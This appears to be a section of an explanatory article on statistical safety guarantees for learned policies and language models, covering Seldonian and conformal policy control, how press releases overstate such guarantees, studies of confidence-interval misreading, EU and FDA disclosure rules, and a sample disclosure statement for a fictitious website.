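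An average over prompts can also hide prompts on which a model is nearly always unsafe. *Lumos* (2025) gives separate bounds for ten prompts, each tried with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards). The probability that Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered safely was at least 0.54 for seven of the prompts and at most 0.21 for the other three.

When a harm is very rare, ordinary sampling may find no examples of it, so the lower bound on its probability is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers generation toward harmful answers to raise this bound while keeping it valid. Such a bound can prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but a low value does not prove that the model is safe.

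### Limiting the departure from a trusted policy

A safety test either accepts a candidate or rejects it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead adjust a candidate until its estimated risk is acceptable. They start with a trusted policy, whose risk is already within the user's limit, and an optimized policy that nobody has tested. The policy they deploy is

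deployed(a|s) ∝ min( optimized(a|s), β × trusted(a|s) ),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the website's trusted policy shows ad B 10% of the time, and the optimized policy shows it 90% of the time. At β = 1/9, the deployed policy is the same as the trusted one. It shows B 50% of the time at β = 1 and 75% at β = 3, and at β = 9 it matches the optimized policy. For a language model, the system generates an answer from one of the two policies, accepts it with a suitable probability, and tries again if the answer is rejected, so neither model needs retraining.

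The algorithm uses importance weights again here because the data for choosing β come from the trusted policy. It tries increasing values of β. For each one, it calculates the weighted average loss in the data after adding one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and a cautiously large weight. It selects the last β before this average first exceeds the user's limit α.

For losses between 0 and B, the theorem guarantees that

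expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε limits how much, in relative terms, the chosen β changes on average when one record is replaced. The theorem requires that the trusted policy's expected loss be at most α, that all the policies give positive probability to the same actions, and that the search always finds an acceptable β. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed limit is 0.24. The abstract promises to enforce the user's risk tolerance, but the theorem does so only up to this extra term. In practice, Prinster and colleagues also approximate the weights, since the exact ones take too long to compute, and the theorem does not cover that approximation.

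The expected loss is an average over the data sets used to choose β as well as over new situations. A Seldonian guarantee instead limits the share of data sets that lead to an unacceptable policy. Suppose the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the limit is 0.05, and ε is negligible. If 90% of data sets led to a policy that never gives harmful answers and 10% to one that gives them half the time, the expected loss would be 0.05. This satisfies the bound on expected loss but violates a Seldonian constraint with δ = 0.05, because 10% of data sets produce an unacceptable policy.

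The reverse can also happen. If 95% of data sets led to a policy with a risk of 0.05 and the other 5% led to one that always does harm, the Seldonian constraint would hold, but the expected loss would be almost 0.10. A bound on expected loss is most useful to someone who will deploy many policies and cares about the total harm. A hospital or company that deploys only one may care more about the chance that its policy is unacceptable.

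#### What the experiments controlled

In the experiment closest to an ordinary chatbot, Prinster and colleagues filtered claims out of finished answers, using a related method of theirs rather than policy control. GPT-4o split GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions into individual claims, and the filter removed those with low confidence scores. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims among those that remained was at or below each target from 0.5% to 10%. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. GPT-3.5 Turbo had labeled the claims true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so this result also depends on a model's labels.

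They tested policy control itself mainly on two problems.

- In the first, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three data sets, with an artificial rule that made some choices unacceptable. Policy control kept the rate of such choices within the limit of 20%, and in some cases the resulting predictions were more accurate than without control.
- In the second, a language model with 14 million parameters wrote sequences of 32 symbols, a simplified version of designing proteins. Without control, over 80% of its sequences soon broke the rules. Limits above 60% slightly improved the best results, since the model wasted fewer attempts.

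A limit of 60% makes sense when a failure only wastes an attempt, but not when it harms someone. Neither problem involved harmful answers from a chatbot. The method would probably struggle with long answers, because their importance weights can become very large. The algorithm might then have to keep β so low that the deployed policy hardly differed from the trusted one.

### Models that defer and agents that act

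A system can also fall back on a safer option case by case, as baseline bootstrapping does for poorly tested actions. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) lets a small model answer a multiple-choice question only if its stated confidence, after a correction, is high enough. Otherwise a human answers. The certificate covers the error rate on the questions the model answers, so the deployer also needs to know how many questions go to people.

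Each step an agent takes depends on what happened before. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that this violates the independence that such bounds require. One solution is to count whole runs instead of steps, as the advertising bounds counted whole visitor histories. If 300 independent runs finish without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1% per run. But runs that share a memory or act on the same files may not be independent, and after an update to the underlying model, the developer has to estimate the failure rate again from new runs.

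## How the guarantees are worded and how people read them

Most people who rely on a guarantee never read its proof. A hospital manager or an advertiser is more likely to see a press release, a product page or a line in a sales presentation. These have little room to state a failure rate, a baseline and seven assumptions.

### From the proof to the press release

In the 2019 *Science* paper on insulin dosing, Thomas and colleagues promise that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm will not return a policy that increases the harm the user specified. This wording is accurate for a Seldonian algorithm, because the probability refers to what the algorithm returns over possible data sets, not to a single policy it has already returned. It is slightly too strong for the insulin algorithm, which relies on the t-test. The supplement calls that algorithm quasi-Seldonian, but the main text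 calls it Seldonian and states the promise without qualification. Thomas and colleagues are more careful about the grade predictions, for which they write "approximately 95% probability."

UMass Amherst's press release, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, goes further. It describes the algorithm in the insulin experiment as one that could improve an insulin pump's controller "while guaranteeing that it would not increase the frequency of hypoglycemia." On its own, this sentence is wrong. The algorithm had an allowed failure rate, and its bound was approximate. The constraint covered an average penalty for low blood sugar, not the frequency of hypoglycemia. The experiment adjusted a calculator for injections before meals, not a pump controller. The release also doesn't mention that the patient was simulated.

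Elsewhere in the release, though, Thomas explains that Asimov's robots were paralyzed because they needed certainty, and that Seldon's answer was to reason about safety in probabilities. A careful reader could infer from this that the guarantee can fail, but not how often.

ScienceAlert's news report did not use the word "guarantee", and it repeated the authors' caution that the experiments were only a proof of principle. But it didn't mention the failure rate or the simulator, and it described a way "to safely predict doses for a person." The report is incomplete rather than false, though a reader could easily believe that somebody had received these doses.

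The authors' cautions are much clearer. They compare their experiments to the common practice of testing classifiers on a standard breast cancer dataset. Such a test can show that a method works, but it doesn't mean that a hospital should use the resulting classifier.

The project's current website, Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, advertises "safe and fair machine learning" and algorithms that make it easier to enforce safety and fairness constraints. The toolkit does make this easier, since users can specify a constraint without designing an algorithm, but "enforce" is too strong for a method that may return an unacceptable solution in up to a fraction δ of data sets. The front page gives no failure rate, lists no assumptions, and doesn't mention No Solution Found, which may well be the first result that a user with little data sees.

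Some of the website's descriptions of later research leave out important conditions. The website says Seldonian algorithms can account for "the constantly changing nature of the real world," but SPIN, the algorithm for changing environments, handles only changes that follow curves the user has chosen in advance. The website also mentions machine-checked proofs of the guarantees. A computer can confirm that a derivation is correct, but it can't confirm that a clinic logged its probabilities correctly.

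In their 2015 paper on off-policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues plotted their confidence in every possible lower bound on the new advertising policy's performance and called the plot "an exceptionally compelling argument for deployment." The guaranteed gain over the current policy was less than 1% with 2 million trajectories, perhaps too little to justify a switch, and about 5% with 5 million. The larger gain is a good argument for using the policy in the simulator, but using it on the real website also requires evidence that real visitors behave like simulated ones. The section's heading, "Digital Marketing using Real-World Data," makes this easy to miss, because the real data were used to build the simulator and not to compute the bounds.

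The paper also describes the plot as bounding "the probability of different levels of degradation in performance." Taken literally, this is the misreading that Thomas warned against in his dissertation the same year, using the example of the executive and the 0.8 bound.

Other researchers state the conditions at the outset. In *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, Jiang and Huang (2020) calculate lower and upper limits on a policy's performance from two sets of functions. One set models the long-term value of each action, and the other models importance weights for single steps instead of whole trajectories. Jiang and Huang state in the abstract that the interval is valid when either set is well specified, which roughly means that the set contains the true function. In the main text, they warn that if an interval's assumption fails, the true value may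 lie outside the interval, and the "lower" limit may even be above the "upper" one.

Jiang and Huang also explain that most of their derivation ignores sampling error, and that their experiments account for it with the bootstrap because the provable margins are usually too loose. Their interval therefore has no confidence level of its own, and someone who sees "valid interval" in a summary would be wrong to assume the usual 95%.

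The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of Ozisik and Thomas's paper on corrupted records suggested warning lay readers that a mathematical safety guarantee does not replace a particular field's safety requirements, so a diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight. In the insulin simulation, for example, a doctor would have wanted to know about the increase in high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover.

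### What readers take 95% confidence to mean

Readers can misunderstand even a complete and accurate statement. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues told psychology students and researchers about a fictitious professor whose experiment gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. They asked the participants to mark six statements as true or false. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false.

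| Statement | First-year students who accepted it | Researchers who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mean is above 0 with a probability of at least 95% | 51% | 38% |
| 2. The mean equals 0 with a probability below 5% | 55% | 47% |
| 3. The hypothesis that the mean equals 0 is likely to be incorrect | 73% | 86% |
| 4. The mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with a probability of 95% | 58% | 59% |
| 5. We can be 95% confident that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 55% |
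| 6. If we kept repeating the experiment, the mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66% | 58% |

The 118 researchers accepted 3.45 statements on average, and the 442 first-year students, who had not yet studied statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and those who rated themselves as more experienced did no better. A correct statement would have been that 95% of the intervals from repeated experiments contain the true mean. Statement 6 instead treats the interval as fixed and the true mean as varying.

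For the website, statement 4 is the claim that always showing ad B has a 95% probability of earning at least 0.26 clicks per visitor. If researchers who use confidence intervals in their work accept such a claim more often than not, an advertising manager probably will too.

Miller and Ulrich objected that respondents may have had an everyday meaning of "probability" in mind. If 95% of such intervals are right and we know nothing else about a particular one, it seems natural to say it has a 95% chance of being right. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015), Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues replied that we usually do know something else. The same interval belongs to several groups of intervals, whose success rates can differ.

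Suppose the company in the advertising example computes the approximate t-test bound for the always-B policy from 10,000 records. The bound is too high in about 4% of all possible logs, which is within the allowed 5%. But the company can count how often ad B appears in its own log. The expected count is 1,000. Among logs with 1,060 showings of B, the estimates tend to be too high and the bound is wrong about 22% of the time. Among logs with 940 showings, it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. A company that finds 1,060 showings could therefore say that the bound is right 96% or 78% of the time, depending on whether it considers all possible logs or only those with 1,060 showings.

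Morey and colleagues also found that the answers did not fit Miller and Ulrich's explanation. If there is a 95% probability that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 (statement 4), there must be at least a 95% probability that it is above 0 (statement 1), whatever "probability" means. Yet only 51% of the researchers and master's students who accepted statement 4 also accepted statement 1. Someone who used the everyday meaning consistently would have accepted the first five statements and rejected the sixth, but only 7 of 151 did.

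García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, criticized the questionnaire because all six of its statements are false and it has no "I don't know" option, so every wrong guess looks like a misunderstanding. They repeated the survey with 313 first-year students and 158 master's students in Madrid, adding two statements they considered correct. The first-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements about equally often, so their answers reflect guessing rather than a particular misreading. The master's students were more inclined to accept the correct ones. Afterward, 144 of the master's students had the chance to mark any answers they would rather have left out; 18 marked all eight, and only 15 marked none.

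This criticism is fair for the figures on first-year students but applies less to researchers, whom the second study did not include. When García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana left out the master's students' guesses, acceptance of the supposedly false statements also went up. They think knowledgeable students read these statements in a way that makes them true.

One of their two added statements says that the claim that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 has a 0.95 probability of being true. Morey and colleagues would reject this for the same reason as statement 4, so the two groups disagree about which answers were right. But both consider statement 6 false, and 58% of the researchers in the original survey accepted it. This is good evidence of widespread confusion, even if the exact percentages depend on the questionnaire.

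### How people read probabilities in medicine and AI

No published study appears to have tested how people read an off-policy or Seldonian guarantee. The closest evidence comes from studies of medical tests and other kinds of AI.

In 1978, researchers asked healthcare professionals how likely it was that somebody who tested positive for a disease had it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test produces about 50 false positives and at most one true positive. Most answers were too high. Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence improve medicine's uncomfortable relationship with Maths?*, add that a repeat of the study 36 years later had similar results.

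Reading δ = 0.05 as the share of returned policies that are unsafe is the same mistake, because δ refers to how often unsafe policies pass the test.

Training may not prevent such mistakes. The clinicians in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, a survey from 2021 and 2022, knew the theory of test results well, but many got a calculation of this kind wrong while highly confident in their answers. Only about half could identify the correct definition of a p-value.

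The nearest parallel among AI methods is conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses, instead of one. The usual guarantee is that the set contains the right answer with a probability of, say, 95%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that this probability is an average over both new cases and the calibration data used to set up the method, but that people mistakenly describe it as a guarantee for the specific set in front of them. The sets can contain the right answer much less often for some kinds of patients than for others.

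*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that an unlucky calibration set can lead to poor coverage. A hospital would then use the same faulty calibration for patient after patient. The paper questions the clinical relevance of the usual guarantee and points to a lesser-known one that accounts for the particular calibration set. The two guarantees differ much as a bound on expected loss differs from a Seldonian constraint, but a short summary could describe either guarantee as "95% guaranteed."

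Showing people how uncertain an AI system is does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed areas an AI system had marked on spinal scans. When they could also see the system's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still catch the system's mistakes.

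*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) cites several studies in which people struggled to tell from confidence values when to trust a prediction. In some situations they made better decisions with values that did not match the true probabilities.

Simple wording can also mislead people. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how 200 people understood four types of explanation of machine learning models. People were especially likely to misinterpret the explanations that were easiest to follow. They drew conclusions that the explanations did not support, and were overconfident in them. The phrase "guaranteed safe" is very easy to follow and may well have the same effect.

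Clinicians ask for more information. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a doctor wanted "shades of confidence," perhaps with confidence intervals, instead of a single score. The physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted error rates and proper validation, and a radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know." A Seldonian algorithm can return No Solution Found, but this may only mean there is too little data. Users need to be told this, or they might take the result as evidence that the current treatment is best.

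It is less clear how well clinicians would understand the figures they ask for. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, research on health professionals has mostly examined whether they accept AI tools, rather than whether they can evaluate a model's performance. The studies above involved students, researchers, clinicians and online volunteers, not the managers who would approve a new advertising policy.

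### What disclosure rules ask for

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply clear and complete instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also help the deployer interpret the system's output, explain how people should oversee the system, and describe any changes the provider has planned.

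*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring and university admissions, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product safety laws.

Instructions that met these requirements would be much more informative than the press release on insulin dosing. A provider would have to mention, for example, that accuracy may fall if the population changes. But the Act does not specifically require an allowed failure rate, the number of runs or how often an algorithm returns nothing. A provider could probably report a 95% bound without explaining what the 95% refers to, although the duty to help deployers interpret the output is a good argument for explaining it. These duties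 would not apply to the example website, because ordinary advertising software is generally not high-risk under the Act.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals more directly with medical devices that change after approval. Its guidance on "predetermined change control plans," finalized in December 2024, lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for specified updates to AI-enabled software. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, the data and tests for each one, and the criteria an update must meet, and assesses the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes. An update that fails its tests should not go into use, just as a failed safety test leaves the current policy in place. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the device's labeling to tell users about the plan and the updates made under it.

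This format would suit an insulin calculator that adjusts its settings every month. The manufacturer could state the failure rate over all planned runs as part of the combined effect. But the guidance is not binding, and it doesn't specify a confidence level or a correction for repeated tests.

### A model statement

Designers of privacy guarantees have faced a similar problem. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person, and a number called ε determines how strong the protection is. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) argues that announcing differential privacy without giving ε is meaningless to users, and so is giving ε without explaining it. The same is true of δ, a second privacy parameter.

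In *We Need a Standard* (2025), researchers interviewed experts about a possible privacy label. Of the ten experts who rated ε for the general public, four considered it very important, four somewhat important and two not important. The experts agreed more on the unit of privacy, which specifies what the guarantee protects, such as one record or one person. Six experts considered it very important for the public, and one called it the only technical thing the public should understand. For an off-policy guarantee, the equivalent is whether δ applies to one run or to a year of runs.

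The statement below is for the example website's decision to show ad B to everyone. The company plans twelve monthly safety tests, so it divides an allowed failure rate of 5% equally among them. With 100,000 records and an estimate of 0.30, this lowers the bound from about 0.26 to 0.247. The website, dates and checks are fictitious.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Result | On January 10, 2027, the policy of always showing ad B passed the safety test. The lower confidence bound on its performance is 0.247. |
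| Measure | Average clicks per visitor. The bound does not cover purchases, or the results for any particular group of visitors. |
| Baseline | 0.21 clicks per visitor, the old policy's average in the same log. Chance could have shifted this average by about 0.003, which the failure rate does not include. |
| Allowed failure rate | If a policy's true average is below 0.21, it passes this test in at most 0.42% of possible data sets. This is not the probability that the approved policy is worse than the old one. |
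| Number of runs | This is the first of twelve monthly tests. Across all twelve, the chance of approving at least one policy below the baseline is at most 5%. |
| Data and method | 100,000 visitors from December 2026, one record each. The company chose the candidate policy from other data and used Hoeffding's bound, which involves no approximation. |
| How often the test returns nothing | In about 68% of data sets if a candidate's true average is 0.26, in about 7% if it is 0.27, and almost never if it is 0.28 or higher. |
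| Assumptions checked | The engineering team repeated the random draws from stored seeds and got the recorded ads. It confirmed that the old policy showed ad B to every kind of visitor with probability 0.10, and that the software used only recorded information. The analytics team removed duplicate visitors and compared the clicks with the ad server's own records. |
| Assumptions accepted without proof | Visitors will continue to behave as they did in December. The marketing director decided that clicks are an adequate measure of success. |
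| Expiry | April 10, 2027, or earlier if the ads, the audience or the software changes. A random 5% of visitors will continue to see the old policy, and the company will withdraw this statement if the new policy does significantly worse than the old one. |

A press release could say this in two sentences: "The new policy passed a test, run on past data, that a policy worse than our baseline would pass less than 1% of the time. This assumes that our records are correct and that visitors keep behaving as they did in December."
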